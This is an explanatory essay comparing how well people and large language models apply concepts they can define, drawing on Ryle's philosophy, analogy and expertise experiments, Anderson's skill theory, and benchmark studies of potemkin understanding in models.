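# Can language models use the concepts they have learnt as well as people can?

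## What is the difference between having a concept and being able to use it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large quantities of human writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They can explain a very wide range of concepts, from supply and demand to natural selection, and are usually correct. Explaining a concept is different from applying it to a problem without being told that it is relevant. Researchers disagree about how well models apply concepts in this way and how they compare with people.

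The sunk cost fallacy shows how someone can have a concept without being able to use it. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot recover, so according to standard economic theory it should not affect what they do next. People commit the fallacy when they carry on with a failing project because of what they have already put into it.

The manager of a small wholesale firm, who once took a course in economics, could be tested on the sunk cost fallacy in three ways. The easiest task is to define it. A slightly harder one is to recognise an instance when asked, which requires telling similar cases apart. A couple who sit through a dull film because they paid for the tickets commit the fallacy, but a couple who stay because they have heard that the second half is better do not. The hardest is to produce an instance of her own, perhaps under a constraint, such as a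 story set in a hospital in which no money changes hands. In all three tasks, the examiner has told her which concept to think about.

At work, nobody tells her when the concept applies. Her firm has spent £400,000 on a stock-control system, and the developers want another £150,000 to finish it. A ready-made product that would do the same job costs £60,000. In a meeting that also covers a late delivery, the developers' morale and a complaint from the warehouse, a director remarks that after spending £400,000 the firm can hardly walk away. The fourth demand is to notice, unprompted, that this remark is an example of the sunk cost fallacy she learnt about on the course.

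After noticing that the concept applies, the manager must still combine it with everything else that matters to the decision, which is the fifth demand. Cancelling the contract brings a penalty of £50,000, which counts because it is a future cost, and retraining the warehouse staff would cost £20,000. The comparison is then £150,000 against £130,000, much closer than it looked at first. The developers have also overrun twice already, so their figure of £150,000 is probably too low. Although the past spending should not be counted as a cost, it is evidence about the next estimate, and a manager who had learnt only to "ignore the past" would discard that evidence.

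Wieldable understanding here means grasping a concept well enough to apply, combine and adjust it in new situations, even when nobody says it is relevant. Showing it fully requires meeting all five demands, which are only roughly in order of difficulty. Many shrewd traders, for example, drop a losing investment at the right moment but could not define a sunk cost.

The third and fourth demands differ in whether the use of the concept is prompted. Use is prompted when the task names the concept or hints at it, and unprompted when the person or model has to recognise without help that it applies. Hints vary in strength. A question that never mentions sunk costs still hints strongly at them if it appears in a quiz on decision-making errors, or if its author has removed every detail except the money already spent and the money still to spend.

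### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before language models existed. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected the doctrine that acting intelligently means first considering the right propositions and then acting on them. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. According to Ryle, the opponent is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and even if he happens to, he may not see that it fits the position or know how to follow it. The first problem is a failure to use the maxim unprompted, while the second would remain even if someone reminded him of it.

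Ryle thought that one more piece of information could not repair the fault, and he adapted a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show why. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument, but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher could go on adding propositions of this kind forever without helping. In Ryle's view, the pupil lacks the ability to infer some facts from others. He concluded that knowing how to do something cannot consist in knowing that certain things are true.

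Philosophers long accepted this view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that it is now in dispute. Its opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On a simple version, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. One objection is that a learner can know this and still be unable to swim, for example when an instructor points to a swimmer and says "that is a way you could swim too". Intellectualists often reply that the learner does not grasp this truth in a practical way, as a set of instructions that she can carry out. Critics find this idea of practical grasp obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name. Intellectualists answer the regress by arguing that people can act on knowledge without first contemplating a proposition, as when someone opens a door by turning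 the knob, so the endless series of prior thoughts never begins.

We can compare models with people without settling this dispute. Both sides accept that someone can recite a game's maxims and still play badly. They disagree about whether to call what is missing a skill or a fuller kind of knowledge, but a test that counts these players' bad moves would give the same result either way.

A second line of work starts from understanding, which most philosophers take to require more than an accurate explanation learnt by rote. Wilkenfeld (2013) argues in *Understanding as representation manipulability* that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could mentally manipulate in useful ways. The manager of the wholesale firm, for instance, should be able to change one part of her picture of the situation and see what follows. If the half-finished system could be sold for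 £100,000, that part of the spending would no longer be sunk, and keeping the system would mean giving up the sale. Alison Hills, another philosopher, instead lists abilities. Someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation of it, put the explanation in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. That last ability is the closest to what the fourth and fifth demands require.

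These accounts have critics. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that understanding why involves abilities such as constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, but denies that this makes it a kind of know-how, because she thinks ordinary knowledge of facts comes with the same cognitive abilities. By contrast, *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) drops the requirement that the representation be accurate, as long as its holder can manipulate it to serve the interests that matter in the context. Ryle might have objected to the whole approach, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* maintains that bringing mental representations into the dispute begs the question against him. The notion of wieldable understanding uses only the practical part of these accounts, what the holder can do with the concept, and is neutral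 on the rest.

Researchers can therefore study how well a model uses concepts without first deciding whether it is conscious or "really" understands. Each of the five demands has a result that an observer can check. For example, an observer can check whether the manager raises the point about the £400,000, and whether a model does so when it is given the minutes of the meeting and asked for advice. There is also evidence that a yes-or-no verdict would hide a good deal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, and finds internal organisation that could support something like understanding. It also finds that models tend to run several quite different mechanisms in parallel, which is a way they differ from human thought. It proposes comparing the two kinds of understanding instead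 of debating whether models understand or not. Such internal differences may or may not affect what a model does with a concept, which is a reason to measure the use directly.

### How a model is made and used

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a passage of existing text. An automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. This process repeats an immense number of times. The training text contains many explanations of the sunk cost fallacy. It also contains many stories of people committing it, most of which don't name the fallacy.

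All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of the kind of answer they want, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. For instance, an attempt at a mathematical problem might earn a reward if the answer is correct.

Once developers release the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and exchanges with users don't change them. Anything the model uses to make a decision therefore comes either from the weights, which store what it learnt in training, or from the text in its prompt, which may include instructions, documents and the earlier part of the conversation. Researchers call the use of information from that text in-context learning. It lasts only as long as the text remains in the prompt, so a new session starts without it unless software has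 saved notes and adds them to the new prompt.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it produces the next, so a concept that appears in the reasoning can shape the answer. This makes the model a fairly literal counterpart to Ryle's chess player. A reader can often see whether the right maxim appeared when it was needed and, if it did, whether the model followed it. This evidence is imperfect because a model can also be influenced by something it never writes down. Ryle's warning that reasoning can itself be done well or badly also applies here, so a longer chain of thought does not guarantee a better answer.

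An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with the help of ordinary software called the harness. The harness assembles the prompt, carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a program or opening a web page, and adds the results to the text for the next step. It repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without needing a person to steer each round. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues summarise this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness" in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They add that the field used to concentrate on learning during training, and that learning at the time of use now plays a growing part.

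The fourth demand matters much more for agents. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has usually done some of the noticing already, because the question picks out what matters. An agent, however, may have spent three hours trying to repair a program one way and have to choose between spending a fourth and starting again. No one has asked it about economics, so it has to notice for itself, in the middle of a long record of error messages, that this is a decision about sunk costs.

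### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model gives bad advice about the stock-control system. The advice alone does not show that the model failed to use what it had, because it might never have had the concept at all. The basic test of a gap therefore needs two measurements: evidence that the model holds the concept, such as a correct definition, and its performance on tasks that call for the concept. The quantity of interest is the share of failures among the cases that pass the first check,

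P(misuse | correct statement),

where the bar means "given". Misuse covers errors in both directions, overlooking the concept where it applies and imposing it where it does not.

A plain failure rate would mix failures to use a known concept with ignorance of the concept. In an invented example, a model correctly defines 95 concepts out of 100 and correctly applies 57 of those 95, while a person defines 20 and applies 16 of them. The model correctly applies far more concepts, but it misuses 40 per cent of those it can define, compared with the person's 20 per cent. Both differences matter, and a single exam score would show neither.

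*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why examinations work for people, and so why a person's correct definition is evidence of more than a good memory. Human misunderstandings are few and orderly. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so a question or two is enough to expose the error.

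Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. Answering those questions correctly therefore shows understanding, provided that the candidate's interpretation belongs to *F*ₕ. This is true of people by definition, but it may not be true of a model. If it isn't, the model can answer every keystone question correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere that someone testing people would have no reason to expect. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that had facades with nothing behind them.

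They use definitions as the keystone and then ask models to classify, produce and edit instances, tasks that correspond roughly to the second and third demands. They call the share of errors after a correct definition the potemkin rate. For questions with only two possible answers, they double the error rate, so that pure guessing scores 1 and a model that gets a quarter of the questions wrong scores 0.5. All of these tasks test prompted use, since each one names the concept.

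Unprompted use is harder to test, because asking for the definition hints at which concept to use. With a model, the experimenter can simply ask for the definition in one session and set the problem in another. Nothing carries over, since the weights do not change. A person who has just defined the sunk cost fallacy will look for it in the problem, and one who sees the problem first may learn something from it before being asked for the definition. Experimenters therefore have to separate the two tasks by days or hide them among others when testing people. Even then, the comparison with a model is fair only if both see the same problem with the same hints.

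The comparison also needs a measured rate of potemkins for people, but the framework assumes that this rate is zero, because by its definition a person who passes the keystone cannot misinterpret the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues judge qualitatively that their tasks are not too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But a definition may be a weaker keystone for people than they assume. They raise this worry themselves with the case of a student who can state the quadratic formula, but whom one might not credit with understanding it until the student had applied it a few times. Ryle's chess player, who knows every maxim by heart and still loses, is another example of a person who can state rules but not apply them well.

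## How well do people use the concepts they have learnt?

Teachers have long complained that pupils learn ideas and then do nothing with them. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who lectured on education in England around the time of the First World War, called such ideas inert. In his lecture *The Aims of Education*, published by The New Republic, he defined them as ideas that the mind merely receives, without using them, testing them or throwing them into "fresh combinations". He considered keeping knowledge alive the central problem of education, according to the Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Whitehead's Philosophy of Education*. A pupil can understand an inert idea perfectly well. For example, the manager who passed her economics course still knows what a sunk cost is, even though she says nothing when a director mentions the £400,000.

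Psychologists later measured how well people use ideas, which Whitehead had not done. They taught people an idea, checked that they remembered it, and then gave them a problem that called for it without telling them to use it.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known of these experiments use a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), 4 of 50 students (8 per cent) found this solution without help.

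Gick and Holyoak also wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads leading to it. He sends his army in small groups, which can pass safely, down different roads so that they arrive at the same time. Among students who could reread this story and knew that it might help, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, although a quarter of those gave an incomplete version.

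Gick and Holyoak tested unprompted use by presenting the fortress story as part of a memory experiment. Students studied three stories for three minutes each, with the fortress story second, and wrote each one out from memory. After a short break they received the radiation problem. The researchers told one group that one of the earlier stories might give a hint, but not which one or how. In that group 11 of 12 students (92 per cent) found the solution, compared with 3 of 15 (20 per cent) in the other. Two of those three gave partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the story equally well.

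Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that researchers use this comparison to study retrieval, which means bringing the earlier problem to mind. Mapping, the work of matching its parts to the new problem, is a separate process. A student who succeeds only after the hint could do the mapping all along but did not think of the story. A rough measure of unprompted use is therefore

*U* = (share who solve the problem without a hint) ÷ (share who solve it once they have the hint).

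For the memory experiment, *U* is 20/92, or about 22 per cent. Gick and Holyoak then dropped the two irrelevant stories and gave everyone the hint after a first attempt. This time 43 per cent succeeded before the hint and 76 per cent in total, so *U* rose to 57 per cent.

Larger, more recent experiments show how much the result depends on what people do with the story. In *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* (Hashemi and Tubau, 2025), one group of undergraduates summarised the story, another drew it, and a third invented a parallel problem. All three groups then did an unrelated task before they saw the radiation problem. The table gives the results for the standard version of the story.

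| Experiment | Solved without a hint | Solved with the hint | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gick and Holyoak, three stories memorised | 20% | 92% | 22% |
| Gick and Holyoak, fortress story only | 43% | 76% | 57% |
| Hashemi and Tubau, summary | 5% | 36% | 13% |
| Hashemi and Tubau, drawing | 16% | 50% | 32% |
| Hashemi and Tubau, parallel problem invented | 63% | 75% | 83% |

The first row compares two small groups of different people, while the others compare the same people before and after the hint. All the figures slightly overstate how often students used the story unprompted, because a few would have solved the problem without any story. Nearly two thirds of the students who wrote summaries failed even with the hint, although most of them had understood the story.

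Inventing a parallel problem probably helps because it forces people to work out which features of the story matter. Comparing examples may do the same. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest that several examples can give the learner a general rule that is easier to apply than any single example. The examples should differ on the surface. In a later experiment in *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning*, a story about a general and one about a fire chief led to more unprompted solutions than two similar stories.

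The evidence is mixed on whether people who are already stuck on a problem will use a helpful story when they come across one. Gick and Holyoak found no sign of this among 20 students who spent ten minutes on the radiation problem before reading about the fortress. But Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had left a problem unsolved later picked up clues to it without being told to. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and compared noticing an analogy to remembering an errand, where someone may know she has a letter to post and still walk past the postbox.

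These experiments test a hard case, because the students had met the idea only once, minutes earlier, in a story about a different subject, and had no reason to connect a memory test with a medical puzzle. The manager has taken a whole course on economics, so she should be more likely to use what she learnt. But the results still count against the assumption that people who can state an idea will use it when it applies.

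### What experts see in a problem

Experience changes which features of a problem people notice, and so which ideas come to mind. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just completed a semester of mechanics. They tended to sort by the objects in the problem, putting problems about rotating discs in one pile and problems about blocks on inclined planes in another. The doctoral students sorted by physical law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects and equations looked different.

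In a second set, problems about the same objects could need different laws, so sorting by object no longer gave the same groups as sorting by law. One student who had taken a single mechanics course labelled two of the problems "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them requires conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student recognised that certain problems were about forces, but still split them into separate piles by the objects involved. A physics professor, who had already spent a long time thinking about how to solve the problems, disagreed with the researchers' classification of only one out of 20.

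This is a small body of evidence, and the second set of results describes individuals. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh later gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. Their *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* reports findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues, so novices and experts may not differ as sharply as the original study suggests. The task is also easier than noticing for oneself that a concept applies, since everyone was told to think about methods of solution.

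### Explaining a zip

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that the ratings fell. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

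*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. This is almost the reverse of inert knowledge, since someone who opens tins every day can use a can opener but may be unable to explain how it works. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes this illusion of understanding, so people may be overconfident more generally as well.

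Studies that compare people with models need to have people produce the definition or explanation, because people's claims to have a concept are poor evidence that they do. Researchers can't assume that experts are free of this problem either. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different.

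### From a stated rule to a skill

In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson proposed an account of how practice turns a fact into something a person can use. In the first stage of his account, the learner knows only facts about the skill and uses general-purpose mental procedures to interpret them one step at a time. The learner has to keep these facts in mind throughout, which is why beginners often repeat instructions to themselves.

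Practice converts the facts into rules that Anderson calls productions. Each has the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN do this". One part of the conversion builds a fact into a rule, so that the learner no longer has to recall the fact. The other part merges rules that regularly follow one another into a single rule. With further practice the learner widens or narrows the conditions under which each rule applies, and successful use strengthens the rule.

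The manager's definition tells her that past spending should not affect a decision. A production for the same idea might be: IF the goal is to decide whether to continue a project, and someone mentions money already spent, THEN leave that money out of the costs. The IF part describes the situation, so the rule can apply without anyone saying "sunk cost". A definition has no IF part, and on Anderson's account the learner acquires one only by solving problems.

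The theory can also explain why someone uses a concept one day and misses it the next. Several productions may fit the same situation, and a specific one overrides a general one only if the mind selects it in time. The expected selection time is *a*/*s*, where *s* is the strength of the production and *a* is a constant, but the actual time varies at random. Suppose the manager also has an old habit of finishing whatever she starts. Her rule about sunk costs is more specific, but she has rarely used it, so *s* is small and she will often follow the habit instead. Anderson uses the same mechanism to explain why young children get irregular word forms right only some of the time.

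Anderson tested these ideas largely through computer simulations, but there is also evidence from learners. Although other theories of skill exist, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe how people first adapt the solution of a worked example, then develop general rules with repeated practice and stop going back to the example.

Anderson estimates that it takes at least 100 hours to become reasonably proficient at any significant cognitive skill. He adds that a student who has spent 100 hours learning to program is still only modestly capable, and that a first language takes tens of thousands of hours. Speed improves according to a power law, so each doubling of practice cuts the time a task takes by about the same proportion. Going from one hour of practice to two therefore brings about the same proportional gain as going from 100 hours to 200.

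### Do people absorb new concepts quickly?

In debates about AI, some people argue that a person can fit a new concept into their picture of the world within hours and then use it widely. Others reply that this takes weeks or months.

There is evidence that people can use a concept soon after learning it. Gick and Holyoak's students could apply a three-minute story to a problem in medicine as soon as they had a hint. Hashemi and Tubau asked 40 students to invent a parallel problem from the standard story, and 25 of them used the idea shortly afterwards without a hint. Anderson (1985) also holds that learners start to form productions (if-then rules) from their first solutions.

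The evidence that people are slow to learn to use concepts comes from more demanding uses. After a semester of mechanics, Chi and colleagues' undergraduates still sorted problems by the objects in them, and the fourth-year student had only partly moved to sorting by laws. Anderson's 100 hours would take ten weeks at ten hours a week, but that figure is for a whole skill made up of many rules, and a single concept might take much less time.

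None of these studies followed people for months after they learnt one new concept, so "weeks or months" is only a reasonable guess. Most likely, people can use a new concept within minutes when something prompts them to, but take far longer to recognise it reliably in unfamiliar surroundings. Anyone who claims that people learn quickly and models do not should specify which of these abilities they mean.

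### Choosing a fair human standard

For concepts that a model learnt in training, the fairest comparison is with an adult who has studied the concept, practised it on varied problems and can still define it, but is not a specialist. Undergraduates who read one story ten minutes earlier would be too low a standard, because a model's training text contains many explanations and examples of most well-known concepts. Experts have years of practice in one field and uneven abilities outside it, so they are too high a standard for general use, but they are the right comparison when someone claims that a model has mastered a field or can do a specialist's job. If a concept first appears in the prompt, the right comparison is with a novice who has just read the same text.

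People also need enough time. In the first sorting experiment by Chi and colleagues, the doctoral students took about 45 seconds per problem on the first attempt, while the undergraduates took about 30, so a tight limit might have penalised the people who were looking beyond the problems' surface features. If a model can write a long chain of thought, the people should be allowed to take notes.

People and language models should have the same reference material when they are compared. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count information they could easily find with a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge. People who are allowed to look things up can recover a definition they have forgotten, but they still have to notice that there is something worth looking up.

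The experiments described here do not measure how often trained adults use a concept they can define when given a realistic problem and no hint, which would be the most useful number. Gick and Holyoak's students had only just come across the idea, and the physicists knew they were supposed to think about methods.

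## Do models apply the concepts they can explain?

Researchers have measured how often language models misuse concepts that they define correctly, although only in tasks that name the concept. The best-known results come from Mancoridis and colleagues, who presented them in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning along with the idea of potemkin understanding. In their notation, a model with the interpretation *f* has potemkin understanding of a concept if it agrees with the correct interpretation *f\** on a keystone set *S*, but not everywhere:

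*f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f\**.

Each case *x* that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin. A high exam score still predicts that the model will do well on similar exam questions, but it may not predict how well the model will use the concept in other ways.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, such as the haiku; nine concepts from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice; and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct.

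The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the classification task, they decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples, and the examples for the biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the models had to write an instance that met extra constraints. An example of a literary technique, for instance, might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In the editing task, they had to change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

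Some of the mistakes look strange. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that did not rhyme, and seemed to recognise this when asked. It also stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third but, given sides of 7 and 2, proposed an impossible length for the remaining side. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

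When models had defined a concept correctly, their average potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Classification questions have only two possible answers, so their potemkin rate is twice the share of wrong answers, which was 27.5 per cent. The other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40 per cent of the generation and editing tasks.

These numbers have caused some confusion. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret. This is fair, but the critique also halves the rates for generation and editing, which makes the models look better than they were. The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate. This must be a mistake, because every model in its table has a higher rate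 and their average is 0.55.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates are a historical record. The rates also vary widely by subject. The table shows plain error rates, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
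| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising concepts from game theory and worst at producing examples of them. The pattern was reversed for psychological biases. A general inability to use known concepts would not produce these results. The error rates seem to depend heavily on what else each task required and on how the researchers graded it.

### How strict was the test?

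The game theory tasks required a lot of calculation. One task was to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Some prompts also required every number in the table to be different. A program checked the answers and failed any that contained an error. Gemini 2.0 failed all of its generation tasks in game theory but misclassified only 18 per cent of the examples, so it probably had more trouble building the tables than understanding the concepts. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so the sample was small. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 graded edits, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects performance in that subject.

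The biases were hard to grade for a different reason. Thoughtful people could disagree about many of the posts. In one, a 19-year-old worries that his girlfriend is secretive and never lets him see her phone, and psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people's motives are selfish. Three psychologists judged each case, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. Claude 3.5 got 31 per cent of these classifications wrong, but the psychologists found no mistakes when it wrote its own examples of biases or edited the posts. On the game theory examples, which have definite answers, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9 per cent. It was the only one of the seven models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

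The biggest weakness is that no group of people attempted the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues also do not report how often the three psychologists disagreed, which would have given a rough idea of how consistently trained people apply these concepts. The LessWrong critic points out that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding, and guesses that people's error rate would be lower than 20 to 30 per cent, but has no data to support this guess.

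People probably also misapply some concepts they can define. Many of Hashemi and Tubau's students understood the fortress story but failed to apply it to the tumour problem even after a hint, although that was a harder task with an idea they had only just met. The potemkin study is therefore good evidence that models of that period often misapplied concepts they could define, but much weaker evidence that they did so more often than people would.

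### Do models agree with themselves?

To find out whether models misunderstand concepts as consistently as people do, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate session, each model then judged whether its own examples fitted the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases, which the researchers again doubled to give a score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, in under 2 per cent.

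However, consistency does not guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2 per cent of cases, but failed 39 per cent of the generation tasks in the main study. It may have misunderstood some concepts consistently, or it may have understood them but failed to meet the tasks' extra constraints.

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automated procedure that can cover any subject. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and produces a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers, and each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. On average, about 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected. The potemkin rate is twice that share, or 0.62.

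The researchers call this a lower bound because the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model accepts. When the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and they count both as misunderstandings. But a wrong grade need not come from misunderstanding the concept. In the example they print, a model correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marks this answer wrong. The researchers had prompted it to accept only answers that were completely correct, including the reasoning. Under these instructions, a model that tends to look for faults would often reject good answers, whatever the subject. This could also explain why o3-mini scored 0.66 here, although it almost never contradicted itself in the simpler test.

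### When background knowledge hides a mistake

There is evidence that newer models do look for faults in this way. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made an altered version of each, either by removing a phrase or by replacing words with related but incorrect ones. They asked five models whether each definition was correct, and tested one, GPT-5.2, both with and without reasoning.

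All the models except Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 90 and 96 per cent of the altered definitions, but they also rejected between 62 and 84 per cent of the genuine ones. Ejaz and colleagues had expected the opposite, that models would recognise the genuine definitions and miss many of the alterations. Opus 4.6 accepted 75 per cent of the genuine definitions and caught only 63 per cent of the altered ones. Average accuracy across the two kinds of definition was 69 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 56 per cent for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

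These figures may exaggerate the models' ignorance. The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print contains the definition but has no place for the term it defines. If the models saw nothing else, some may have rejected correct definitions because they could not tell which term was meant. The models also did not have to define the terms first, so we cannot tell which errors came from ignorance and which from failing to use what the models knew. No software engineers took the test for comparison.

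Models sometimes accepted an incomplete definition even after stating the missing condition themselves. In 78 cases, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted an altered definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. One was the definition of standby redundancy, which the standard defines as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element. The altered version left out "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 included this condition when it paraphrased the definition, but then judged the incomplete version correct.

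Opus 4.6 made the same kind of mistake with demand paging, a technique for managing a computer's memory. The altered definition no longer said where the computer moves the pages of data. Opus 4.6 correctly explained that they go into main memory, but still accepted the definition.

An engineer reading quickly might well do the same. Most writing leaves something out, and readers who fill the gaps from background knowledge usually understand it better. This is a mistake only when the job is to check the exact wording. A model may therefore know a concept well and still miss that someone else has stated it badly.

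Many of the other errors were also about how strict to be. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 explanations in which Opus 4.6 had accepted an altered definition, and 62 per cent of them identified or discussed the problem before dismissing it as unimportant. They also read 50 in which GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rejected a genuine definition. In 62 per cent of these, the model criticised the definition accurately but required more of it than a definition needs. Clearer instructions about the required standard might have prevented some of these errors, but the researchers used only one prompt.

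### Repeating the test on newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the original potemkin tasks on newer models. The closest equivalent uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 of these puzzles.

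Instead of defining the rule, each model wrote a short computer program that carried it out. The model also had to judge whether five pairs of grids followed the rule, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first grid. The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in their ordinary form, but passed all five of the new tests on 21 to 58 per cent. The drop for individual models was 25 to 52 percentage points.

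Some of this drop is to be expected when a model must pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). Every model did better than multiplying its scores on the separate tests would predict, because it tended to pass every test on easy puzzles and fail several on hard ones.

Beger and colleagues checked whether using a rule in different ways exposes more failures than using it repeatedly in the same way. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. When given each of the five tests once, it failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent when given a single test five times. Without the test that required a new pair of grids, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore seem to come from general unreliability,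 and only a few from moving between uses of a rule.

The models also contradicted their own programs. When a model wrote a program that worked on the puzzle's examples but then answered another test wrongly, its answer matched the program's output in only 21 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model was not consistently following a mistaken rule of its own. This is partly to be expected, because a wrong answer must contradict a fully correct program. The figure does not measure how often models made mistakes after writing a working program.

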